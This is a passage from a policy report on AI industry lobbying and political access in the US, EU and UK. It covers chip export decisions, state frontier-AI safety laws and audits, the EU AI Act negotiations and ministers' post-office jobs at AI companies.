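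Huang also told House members that he and Trump had exchanged disappearing messages. Federal law requires presidents to preserve records of official business, but nobody can subpoena a message that no longer exists. Huang often testified that he did not recall events, so he and Trump may now be the only witnesses to parts of the decision on the H200. Congress can still question other officials. Lutnick is due to testify to the Banking Committee in private on 17 December, and the committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

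### The chip provisions in the defence bill

In 2025 several lawmakers wanted to use the annual defence bill to make chip makers serve American buyers before Chinese ones, but Congress left the provision out. In her opening statement at the December hearing, Warren attributed its defeat to Huang's lobbying (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The White House also opposed tighter limits, so the provision may have failed even without his lobbying.

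Republicans kept trying to restrict chip sales to China. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for Mast's AI Overwatch Act, according to Roll Call (2026), though Trump's White House opposed the policy. The bill would have required the administration to notify Congress before allowing AI chip exports to China and other adversaries, and would have let Congress block them. In November 2026 lawmakers circulated a version for the new defence bill that would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. They also proposed parts of the Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling measure that the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) approved in March. Lau and colleagues report that the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both support adding chip restrictions.

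A ban written into law would make personal access to the president matter much less, because he could no longer lift it after a conversation with a chief executive. Trump could veto the whole defence bill, as he did in December 2020, but Congress overrode him then. The ban would also be hard to relax if the administration's argument about Huawei proved correct.

### What a connection is worth

In *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (2001), the economist Raymond Fisman studied Indonesia under President Suharto, whose relatives and friends had stakes in many large companies. A consulting firm in Jakarta had rated business groups from 1 to 5 by how much they depended on Suharto, and Fisman applied the ratings to 79 listed companies. He then compared how their share prices moved during six rounds of rumours between 1995 and 1997 that Suharto's health was failing.

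The more dependent companies lost more in every episode, and the gap was wider when the rumour was more serious. When a rumour pushed the whole market down by 1%, a company rated 5 lost roughly one percentage point more than a company rated 1. Investment bankers told Fisman that Suharto's sudden death would have cut the market by about 20%. On that assumption, more than a fifth of the best-connected companies' value came from their ties to him. That estimate is uncertain because investors might react differently to a death than to a rumour.

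The method works because a rumour about Suharto's health gave investors no new information about how well any company was run. Huang's resignation changed more than Nvidia's connection to Trump. Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in market value in the days that followed, and its shares opened 33% higher when he came back. But investors had also lost the founder who had run the company for more than three decades, during a spy scandal that made tighter export controls more likely. When he returned, they also had the government's assurance that he was not a security risk. There is also no set of similar companies with which to compare Nvidia.

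Share price moves on the day a policy changed don't measure the value of Huang's access either. When the administration reversed the H20 restriction in July 2025, Nvidia's shares rose by up to 5%, or about $200 billion, and shares in AMD, which Huang does not run, rose by up to 8.5%. These increases reflect how much investors valued the new policy, minus whatever they had already expected. The value of Huang's access is the policy's value to Nvidia multiplied by how much his access raised its chances. If it raised them by ten percentage points, it was worth about $20 billion on that one decision, but it was worth nothing if the trade talks would have led to the same result without him.

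American studies using Fisman's approach have reached different results. Fisman and several colleagues found in 2012 that news about Vice President Dick Cheney's health or political prospects had no measurable effect on the value of companies with ties to him. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found in 2016 that when Timothy Geithner was nominated as Treasury Secretary during the financial crisis, financial firms with ties to him gained about 12% over ten trading days compared with similar firms without ties. Geithner would have wide discretion over which banks to help and how. Commerce and the president have similar discretion over chip exports, so the Geithner result is probably the better guide to Nvidia. A researcher could test this by comparing Nvidia's shares with those of other chip makers whenever news casts doubt on Trump's health or hold on power.

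### Elon Musk and the Abu Dhabi project

In the spring of 2025, few people in business had better access to Trump than Elon Musk, who was one of Trump's largest donors and a special government employee. That May, shortly before Trump's tour of the Gulf, Musk learned that OpenAI was about to join a huge data centre project in Abu Dhabi with the Emirati company G42, according to The Wall Street Journal. He reportedly told G42 officials that Trump would not approve the plan unless it included his company, xAI. Trump and his aides reviewed the terms again and went ahead, and OpenAI announced the project on 22 May without xAI.

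As a refused request, this case is more informative than another story of a friend who got his way. It is good evidence that even the closest access did not guarantee the result, though it rests on unnamed sources and Musk's relations with the White House were already getting worse. Two weeks after the announcement, he and Trump quarrelled in public, and Tesla's shares fell by 14% in a day. Compared with Huang's resignation, that fall is a closer parallel to the rumours Fisman studied, because Tesla kept its chief executive and lost mainly his standing with the president. But investors were also worried about a bill that would end tax credits for electric cars.

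Another difference was that Huang wanted permission to sell more American products, which suited a president who likes export deals, while Musk wanted a change that could have delayed an agreement Trump was eager to announce. Musk was also asking Trump to side with him against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had launched his own data centre programme at the White House that January with Trump beside him.

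## Competition between AI companies over the rules

Musk wanted Trump to delay one project that excluded Musk's company. A company can also gain from a rule that applies to everyone if the rule costs its competitors more.

### Raising rivals' costs

Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared it with predatory pricing, in which a large firm loses money at first by charging very low prices and profits only if its competitors leave the market. Higher costs make competitors produce less, so the large firm can raise its price or sell more immediately, even if they all stay in business. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which can shut out competitors at almost no cost to the firm behind it.

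The strategy is profitable if it raises the price the firm can charge by more than it raises the firm's average cost. Consumers usually lose, though Salop and Scheffman say consumers may gain if the measure also makes them want the product more, as a good safety standard might.

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to pay for audits and paperwork that cost $20 million a year, however many customers it has.

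| | Large laboratory | Small laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $40 billion | $100 million |
| Cost of the law | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.05% | 20% |
| Profit before the law | $4 billion | $10 million |
| Profit after the law | $3.98 billion | Loss of $10 million |

The small laboratory closes. If the large one picks up half of the small one's $100 million in sales and earns 50 cents on each extra dollar, it gains $25 million, which is $5 million more than the law costs it. It breaks even if it picks up 40% of those sales. If it already did nine-tenths of the required work, the law would cost it only $2 million, and it would break even at 4%.

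Early work on raising rivals' costs dealt with costs that rise with output, as Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs*. A fixed cost gives a surviving competitor no reason to charge more, so a large laboratory gains from a small one's fixed costs only if the small one closes or never opens.

American state laws on frontier AI mostly avoid burdening small developers. California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 put their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A $20 million compliance cost would be 4% of revenue for a company just above that threshold, which might discourage growth a little. The difference in burden between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is trivial. Other kinds of rule can still favour one large company over another. Liability for what strangers do with a model falls hardest on developers that let anyone download their models, and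 a ban on chip exports falls on chip makers.

### What the companies have asked for

The table lists positions seven companies have taken since 2023. It draws on their letters about a California bill, SB 1047, submissions to the White House in March 2025, and executives' public statements. A dash means the company has made no prominent demand on the subject.

| Company | Safety duties | Preemption | Open-weight models | Chip exports | Commercial interest |
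|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047 in 2024; backed audits in Illinois in 2026 | Asked for it in 2025 | Released two in 2025, but sells mainly closed models | Limits on China, easier sales to friendly countries | One national rule; data centres abroad |
| Anthropic | Binding tests and audits | At first only under a strong federal law; later, mainly a federal floor | Keeps its own models closed | Stricter limits | Weaker Chinese competitors; a reputation for safety |
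| Google | Opposed SB 1047 | Asked for it in 2025 | Publishes its smaller Gemma models | Looser limits on cloud providers | Cloud sales abroad; one national rule |
| Meta | Opposed SB 1047; did not publicly oppose SB 53 | In favour | Wants few restrictions | – | Earns from advertising, so it can give models away |
| Microsoft | Proposed licences for the most capable models in 2023 | In favour | Publishes small models and hosts other companies' | Easier sales to allies; American buyers served first | Needs scarce chips and runs data centres abroad |
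| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed SB 1047; wants rules on how people use AI, not on how companies develop it | Strongly in favour | Wants few restrictions | – | Owns stakes in startups that build on open models |
| Nvidia | – | In favour | Publishes its own and encourages others | Looser limits | Sells chips to anyone who runs models |

Chip exports divide the companies most clearly. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft and Amazon supported a proposal that year to give American chip buyers priority. Nvidia, which supplies both companies, opposed it. The proposal would have given Microsoft and Amazon more chips and left Nvidia with less freedom to choose its customers.

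### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 in 2024 to cover new models that cost more than $100 million to train. The Hill describes the bill as much stricter than the framework California later adopted, with safety testing before release and responsibility for potential harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did several prominent California Democrats in Congress. Musk supported it, although it would have bound xAI.

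Legislators made several of the amendments Anthropic asked for, dropping a planned state regulator and limiting the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it regulated models based on their size, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings.

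In 2025 Wiener took a narrower bill, SB 53, directly to the large developers. He worked with Newsom's office and followed an expert report that Newsom had commissioned, according to *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025). OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose it, though OpenAI had asked Newsom to count companies that signed federal or European safety agreements as complying with California's rules. Anthropic backed the bill near the end of the session and was the only major AI company to support it publicly, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025).

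The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also creates a channel for reporting serious incidents to the state's emergency office, protects whistleblowers, and sets civil penalties that the attorney general enforces (Governor of California, 2025). An earlier version would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and send the results to the attorney general, but legislators removed that requirement (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026).

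### New York and the federal attempts to override the states

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to replace much of it with provisions closer to California's. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result and asked for a federal law. The super PAC network Leading the Future fought the Act and later campaigned against its co-author, Alex Bores.

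In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft urged the Senate to keep the moratorium. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued against it in The New York Times, and Republican governors and attorneys general who wanted to keep their own states' laws also objected. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Its supporters tried to add it to the annual defence bill that autumn and failed.

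Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. It created the task force to challenge those laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered onerous and withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. The order may have discouraged other states, but it did not stop the three with the most important laws. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act about a week after the order, and Illinois and California both passed AI legislation in 2026.

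### Illinois's audits

The first Illinois bill that OpenAI supported, SB 3444, was very favourable to developers. As summarised in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), it would have freed developers from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, as long as they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Developers could also qualify by agreeing to follow European safety requirements. After criticism, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that the company's blanket support had been an oversight and that it had never backed the liability shield, according to *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*.

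OpenAI then endorsed SB 315, a different bill that requires yearly audits. Anthropic says it was the first AI laboratory to support the bill. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the audits. According to the Springfield Business Journal, its representative told a committee that Illinois would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards.

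Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Senate passed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports that the Senate replaced the bill's entire text before passing it in May 2026. Five senators, all Republicans, did not vote for it, and the House passed it unanimously, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Illinois requires an audit every year, while New York requires only one, when a developer first becomes large enough for its law to apply.

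Under the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, from 2028 auditors must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not tie their pay to the result. Auditors check whether the developer follows its own framework, but they need not judge whether the framework is good, so a developer with modest promises could pass easily.

### California's rules for auditors

California was the first to address the missing standards. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, began in 2025 as a plan for private organisations to certify AI systems. Certification might have protected developers in lawsuits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. By July 2026 the bill instead proposed a state commission to write two sets of standards for auditors, one for minimum compliance and a tougher one for safety. Safety groups supported it. TechNet opposed it for adding to a patchwork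 of state rules, and the California Chamber of Commerce argued that seven commissioners could not have the expertise to judge every use of AI.

The bill Newsom signed on 9 September no longer included the commission or either set of standards. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency designates qualified auditors, but developers don't have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The companion law, AB 1405, will let only registered auditors conduct AI audits from 2029. It also bars them from checking their own earlier work, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Days after signing SB 813, Newsom ordered officials to speed up implementation of both laws and to consider placing auditors inside frontier AI companies.

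The trade associations TechNet and the Chamber had opposed AB 1405, arguing in part that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standards, then resisted a commission to write them. These positions are in tension, though the associations can reply that they wanted national or international bodies to write the standards. Despite the lack of standards, California required independent child safety audits of companion chatbots that same month, in a law described in Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. It did not impose an independent audit requirement on frontier developers.

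### The industry's change of view in June 2026

Most of these companies had spent 2025 asking Washington to leave them alone and to restrain the states. In June 2026, after the export order against Anthropic's models, the administration pressed OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to partners the administration approved. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), summarising a Politico report, quotes Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association on the "real need for a formal process" instead of a one-off licence for each release. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that executives at frontier AI companies told Politico this improvised approach was more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed.

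The companies were also afraid to complain. An adviser to several of them said they were "walking on eggshells" because they worried that pressing the White House for answers might bring export controls on their own models. Their public statements from that month therefore probably understate how unhappy they were.

A company can ask for a formal process without asking for strict rules, because a predictable review makes planning easier. If a review always takes 30 days, the company can sign contracts and book computing power around it. It cannot plan this way if the wait could be anything from no time to six months, even if the average is also 30 days. An improvised system also favors companies with the best access to officials, so those with poor access have the most to gain from written rules.

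According to Mondaq, by late September top AI executives were at the White House endorsing industry self-regulation over government oversight, while Newsom was still considering California's latest AI and privacy bills. Gold (2026) wrote in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that the executives were also bracing for a Democratic Congress. A company that expects rules to tighten soon has reason to stay on good terms with both parties.

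### Whether positions follow commercial interest

Critics can usually find a commercial interest behind a company's position after the company has taken it. They could say Anthropic wants to burden competitors if it supports audits, or to save money if it opposes them. The claim that commercial interest explains every position means little unless it rules out some positions a company could take.

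If commercial interest explains companies' positions on AI rules, companies in similar situations should take similar positions. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products to similar customers, and SB 1047 would have bound both. Yet they disagreed about SB 1047 in 2024, and only Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53. Anthropic may have believed more strongly in the danger, or it may have valued a reputation for safety with corporate customers. Its stance also hurt the company politically, because officials in the Trump administration resented it. Musk's support for SB 1047 also seems to conflict with his commercial interest, although xAI was then behind the leaders and might have gained if the law had slowed everyone down.

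Supporting SB 315 requires less sacrifice from AI companies than it appears to. If the audits cost $20 million a year, that is about 0.04% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2026. A company that already pays outside evaluators also has an interest in a law that makes its competitors do the same, which is a mild form of raising rivals' costs. SB 315 resembles the laws in California and New York, so a developer can use the same documents to meet most of the requirements. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three laws together as essentially a national framework.

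Amodei's June 2026 call for binding regulation goes further than Anthropic's position in 2024, when the company said only that testing would probably become a legal requirement one day. The committee's analysis of SB 813 quotes his proposal that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests, as it would ground an unsafe aircraft. The proposal is better evidence of sincerity than Anthropic's support for audits, because a blocked model could cost the company billions. But other developers would face the same rule, and Anthropic might expect to pass the tests more easily than they would.

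The content of the bills changed most between 2024 and 2026. OpenAI and Meta fought a bill that could have held them responsible for harm, and accepted or tolerated later ones that mainly required disclosure. This pattern fits their commercial interests well. Public endorsements are also incomplete evidence of a company's position, because a company can praise a bill while a trade association it funds tries to weaken the expensive parts.

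### What happened to the security provisions

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone who copies them has the model, so protecting them from foreign spies is one of the main security problems in frontier AI. The table compares the texts of the vetoed California bill and two later laws.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) |
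|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting weights | Reasonable protection, including against sophisticated attackers | Developer describes and follows its own practices | As in SB 53 |
| Reporting stolen weights | If the theft demonstrably raised the risk of mass harm | Only if death or injury results | Only if death or injury results |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
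| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | Not banned | Not banned |
| Yearly independent audit | Required | Not required | Required from 2028 |
| Maximum fine, first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, if harm or an imminent threat resulted | $1 million | $1 million |

Most surprisingly, neither state law would require an American company to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied the weights of its best model if nobody was hurt. A publicly traded company might have to disclose the theft to investors, but only if it was material to them. A reporting duty with no threshold would produce many useless reports, for instance whenever an employee opened the wrong file. SB 1047's wording would have avoided this without making the duty to report depend on someone being hurt.

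Maximum fines also fell sharply. For a model trained with $1 billion worth of computing, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million. The later limit was $1 million, or about 11 minutes of sales at Anthropic's May revenue.

Some provisions survived or improved. Illinois restored the audit that California had dropped, and it gives developers 72 hours to report serious incidents, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which the public may never see. In California's SB 813, legislators added cybersecurity lapses to the grounds for suspending an auditor, which is sensible because auditors may see a developer's secrets.

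These texts don't show who asked for each change. The laws omit the broad duties that companies fought in 2024, which would have let a state intervene before a disaster. The companies may have been right that states are badly placed to stop foreign spies, but no federal law requires developers to protect their model weights either.

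## Lobbying and job moves in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to protect them from theft. France, Germany and Italy tried to keep binding duties of this kind out of the Act in late 2023, after two start-ups had lobbied the French and German governments. Joe Biden was US president at the time, so Donald Trump's way of governing cannot explain the lobbying or the three countries' position.

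### How three governments came to oppose binding duties

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 to regulate uses of AI, such as hiring or policing. In June 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of general-purpose models, also called foundation models, regardless of how customers used them. National governments had to agree to the final text.

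The heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft came to Europe to lobby, but Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a campaign group critical of corporate lobbying, argues that two European start-ups had the decisive influence. Mistral AI, founded in Paris in April 2023, had 22 employees and met the head of the Commission's digital department just over two months after it started. Aleph Alpha, a German start-up, had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November. In its lobbying papers, it argued that the law should regulate applications and not the models, which became the German government's position. After a dinner with President Macron, the founder of another French start-up wrote that "the highest instance of the state" had announced something he himself had said a week earlier.

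On 9 November, a technical committee meeting broke down over opposition to any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended it two hours early. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) describes a sudden U-turn by France, Germany and Italy under pressure from national AI companies. Later that month, the three governments issued a joint paper rejecting "untested norms" in favour of "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) reports that they proposed no sanctions at first.

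Negotiators reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data. Stricter duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, which the Act presumes to pose a systemic risk. Their developers must test them, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against attack. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. Corporate Europe Observatory says only OpenAI's GPT-4 crossed the 10^25 threshold at the time.

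The campaign group calls this capture because the deal dropped most of the binding duties that Parliament wanted, such as checks on fundamental rights. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the result "perfectly manageable for us". But the three governments did not get their main request, since the remaining duties are binding and carry fines, and codes are only a way for developers to show that they comply.

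It is uncertain how much influence the start-ups had. According to an internal memo, the German economy ministry wanted to be "visible" in AI as early as April 2023, so it already had a reason to support a national champion. Still, the U-turn suggests the start-ups had some influence, and Aleph Alpha probably supplied the argument for regulating only the uses of AI.

### Cédric O and Mistral

Cédric O was France's secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022. Fortune (2025) names him, with Mistral's founding advisers, as a major shareholder in the company. After he left government, France's ethics watchdog, the HATVP, barred him for three years from lobbying or owning shares in the technology sector, according to Digital Watch's *French government under scrutiny for alleged controversial Influence*. Corporate Europe Observatory says the ban applied to lobbying his former colleagues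 in government.

It also calls him Mistral's main lobbyist. He helped start an open letter from 150 European companies against the draft Act, and sat with Mensch on the French prime minister's committee on generative AI. His Mistral shares reportedly earned him €23 million, presumably on paper, since Mistral was not publicly traded.

As a minister in 2022, he had said, "we need more regulation." At the time, the Commission's proposal contained little about models themselves, so he could have supported it and sincerely opposed Parliament's additions, though critics treat the contrast as proof that the shares changed his mind. Either way, his stake gave him a strong reason to oppose the additions.

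In the French Senate, the centrist Catherine Morin-Desailly accused O and Mistral of influencing the government's position to weaken the Act, PYMNTS reported. The digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, denied the allegations and said that preventing conflicts of interest was the watchdog's job. The HATVP confirmed in June 2024 that it had opened a file on O, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024). Opening a file is not a finding that he broke the rules. A ban on lobbying is hard to apply to someone the government has invited to advise it.

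### Sovereignty as an argument for lighter rules

The AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. Security therefore entered the debate mainly as "sovereignty", meaning Europe's ability to manage without foreign technology. Signatories of the open letter claimed that the Act would endanger this sovereignty. In a Mistral AI policy publication, Mensch warned that reliance on foreign technology exposes Europe to surveillance and strategic weakness.

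That worry is reasonable, since the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models also cut off its European customers. But lighter rules are a poor remedy for dependence, because they also benefit American developers. In 2023 the strictest duties would have applied to OpenAI but not to Mistral, so scrapping them would have helped OpenAI first. Mistral had reason to care about them only if it expected to build much larger models. Governments could have kept the safety duties and supported Mistral with computing power or public contracts, which is the kind of alternative to look for when applying Stigler's tariff test.

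In February 2024, two months after the AI Act deal, Mistral announced a partnership in which Microsoft would invest €15 million and distribute its models. *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024) quotes Microsoft's president as saying the talks took "some months of work". Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The overlap does not prove that it was, and a small American investment need not end a company's independence. But Mistral was negotiating with Microsoft while its supporters appealed to sovereignty, and knowing this would have helped governments judge that argument.

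### The code of practice

The Commission appointed independent experts to write the code of practice for general-purpose models, and about a thousand people and organisations took part. CCIA, a trade association for large technology companies, asked the Commission to delay the Act until at least 12 months after codes, guidance or standards were available. The experts finished the code in July 2025, so this delay would have postponed that August's duties on these models by about a year. Mensch and other European executives asked for a two-year pause.

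The companies did not get the delay they wanted, and the duties took effect on time. Mistral signed the code anyway, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days, even if nobody is hurt. The laws of California and Illinois do not require this.

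### The Digital Omnibus

Companies had more success with the rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. In October 2025 the Commission said it was not considering a pause, according to Euronews (2025), but on 19 November it proposed one in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. The law firm Slaughter and May attributes the delay to intense business lobbying and perceived pressure from the Trump administration.

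Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the Commission's proposal with companies' lobbying papers, clause by clause. Some clauses closely match what the lobbyists requested. For example, two trade associations asked that companies no longer have to publicly register systems they judge not to be high-risk, and the Commission proposed exactly that. Other clauses match only loosely. Google wanted companies to be able to refuse people's requests for their personal data if answering took disproportionate effort, while the Commission proposed letting them refuse requests that abuse the right of access. Even a close match doesn't prove that companies persuaded the Commission, especially where a change has an independent justification. For example, many of the technical standards for high-risk systems were unfinished,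 so companies could not have known exactly how to comply.

Companies far outnumbered civil society organisations in the consultation. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) counts 114 companies and nine civil society organisations among the 138 participants in five Commission workshops.

The AI part of the package entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), it postpones most high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. The firm does not list the end of public registration among the changes. The law also bans AI tools that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and gives the Commission's AI Office more power over developers of general-purpose models. DIGITALEUROPE, the industry association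 that published *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026), had wanted deeper reform, and Meta had wanted the whole Act paused.

Lobbying therefore delayed the rules on how people use AI more than the rules on frontier models. The delay still weakens security, because operators of critical infrastructure can use AI for another 16 months without the Act's main safeguards.

The Trump administration made a difference in this round. In February 2025 Meta's Joel Kaplan said the company would seek Trump's help whenever it felt European rules discriminated against it. In March 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, postponed a €1 billion fine on Google, reportedly to avoid American retaliation. By contrast, in 2023 European companies had mostly worked through their own governments.

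### What the EU Transparency Register records

Meta declares the highest lobbying budget of any company in the EU, at €10 million or more a year. Amazon declares €9 million, Apple €8 million and Microsoft €7 million, according to LobbyControl's May 2026 data. Meta's lobbying budget in Washington is far larger. Agence Europe names OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral among recent arrivals adding to lobbying spending in Brussels.

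LobbyControl puts the technology sector's lobbying spending at €73 million, counting only the 23 organisations that declare at least €1 million each. Its January paper with Corporate Europe Observatory puts spending by the whole digital industry at €151 million, up from €113 million in 2023.

The register differs from the American system in several ways.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
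| Duty to register | Required by law, with penalties | Not required by law, but senior Commission officials should meet only registered lobbyists |
| Spending | A total each quarter, rounded to $10,000 | A range, once a year |
| Meetings | Not listed | Commissioners, their staff and senior managers publish theirs |
| Officials covered | Federal | EU institutions, not national governments |

American filings are better evidence of spending than European records, but weaker evidence of access. Corporate Europe Observatory could calculate that 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with companies and their associations, but nobody could do the same for the White House. Published meeting records also help outsiders request more information. In one document request, Pouré gave the dates of three meetings that Mistral had in 2025 with commissioners or their staff, and asked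 for the minutes.

The spending figures are uncertain. Daniel Freund (2026), a Green member of the European Parliament, says that the lack of effective sanctions harms the quality of the data. Declared budgets can be too high as well as too low, and LobbyControl found 16 organisations whose figures were implausibly high. The register's largest gap is national lobbying, so it does not cover Aleph Alpha's meetings with German ministers in 2023 or the French start-ups' dinner with Macron.

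### Sunak, Osborne and the British appointments rules

Rishi Sunak, Britain's prime minister until July 2024, became a paid senior adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025, while still a member of Parliament. Former ministers must seek advice on any job they take within two years of leaving office. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) gave that advice at the time.

ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on Anthropic found no sign that the job was a reward. Sunak had met the company once in office, at a round table in May 2023, and the government knew of no decision he had made about Anthropic in particular. But he had launched the AI Safety Institute, which now works with Anthropic on security research, and the committee thought he could appear to give the company unfair access. It set five conditions:

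1. He may not use privileged information from his time in office.
2. He may not lobby the UK government for Anthropic or use his government contacts to help it.
3. He may not advise it on bids or contracts with the UK government.
4. He may advise it only on strategy, economics and geopolitics, where this does not conflict with his time as prime minister.
5. He may not initiate any contact with the UK government on its behalf.

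The first has no end date. The others expired in July 2026, nine months after Sunak took the job. Anthropic agreed in writing to keep him away from lobbying, and he said he would give his pay to a charity he had founded with his wife.

ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on Microsoft sets nearly the same conditions, although the government spends about £1.4 billion a year with Microsoft and Sunak had announced a £2.5 billion investment by the company. The committee was mainly responding to the office Sunak had held. His former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, had already joined Anthropic's external affairs team in May 2025, subject to conditions recorded in ACOBA's *Liam Booth-Smith* (2025). Any two-year limits on Booth-Smith had ended by mid-2026.

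George Osborne, a former chancellor, faced no such conditions when he became managing director of OpenAI for Countries in January 2026. He had left government in 2016, according to UKTN (2025), so the two-year period covered by the rules ended in 2018. OpenAI for Countries helps governments adopt the company's technology and build data centres. Osborne's job is therefore to deal with governments, but the rules did not restrict him as they did Sunak, whose role was internal. A time limit makes sense if contacts and information lose value over time, and the studies of American lobbyists suggest that contacts do so once the politicians concerned leave office. Osborne's party had also lost power in 2024, so OpenAI may have wanted his experience and reputation abroad more than his contacts in London.

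ACOBA's advice had no legal force, and its former chair, Lord Pickles, called it "toothless", according to the Institute for Government's *Jobs after government*. The government closed ACOBA on 13 October 2025, days after ACOBA finished Sunak's letters. The prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards now handles former ministers, and the Civil Service Commission handles senior officials. Thomas-Symonds (2025), the minister responsible, told Parliament that the prime minister may ask former ministers to repay their severance after a serious breach, but the Institute for Government notes that forcing them to repay would require a new law. Severance is three months' ministerial salary, or about £17,000 for a cabinet minister, which would do little to deter someone with a well-paid job at a technology company.

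American law penalizes former officials who lobby too soon after leaving office but does not stop them from advising behind the scenes. British conditions can restrict that advice too, and the watchdog publishes its reasons, so journalists can at least check whether a former minister follows the conditions.

In its two letters on Sunak, the committee considered whether his knowledge would give a company an unfair advantage. It did not examine national security as a separate question, and left the protection of secrets to other laws. France has begun to check for foreign influence as well. The HATVP (2026) examined that risk in 30 proposed moves by former senior officials to private employers in 2025, and since October that year it has also run a register of people who lobby for foreign interests.

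## National security as reason and as pretext: the Pentagon and Anthropic

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to lift two limits on the military's use of its model, Claude. National security was the government's stated reason for trying to cut Anthropic off from federal work and from every company that sells to the military. One court concluded that Hegseth was punishing the company for its public criticism, while another concluded that he had acted on a reasonable concern about military operations.

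### How American courts look for a pretext

A pretext is a stated reason that is not the real reason for a decision, though it may still be true. If a police officer stops a car for a broken tail light because he wants to search it, the tail light is a pretext even though it is broken. So proof that Anthropic posed some risk would not show why Hegseth acted, and the risk could be real even if he was angry.

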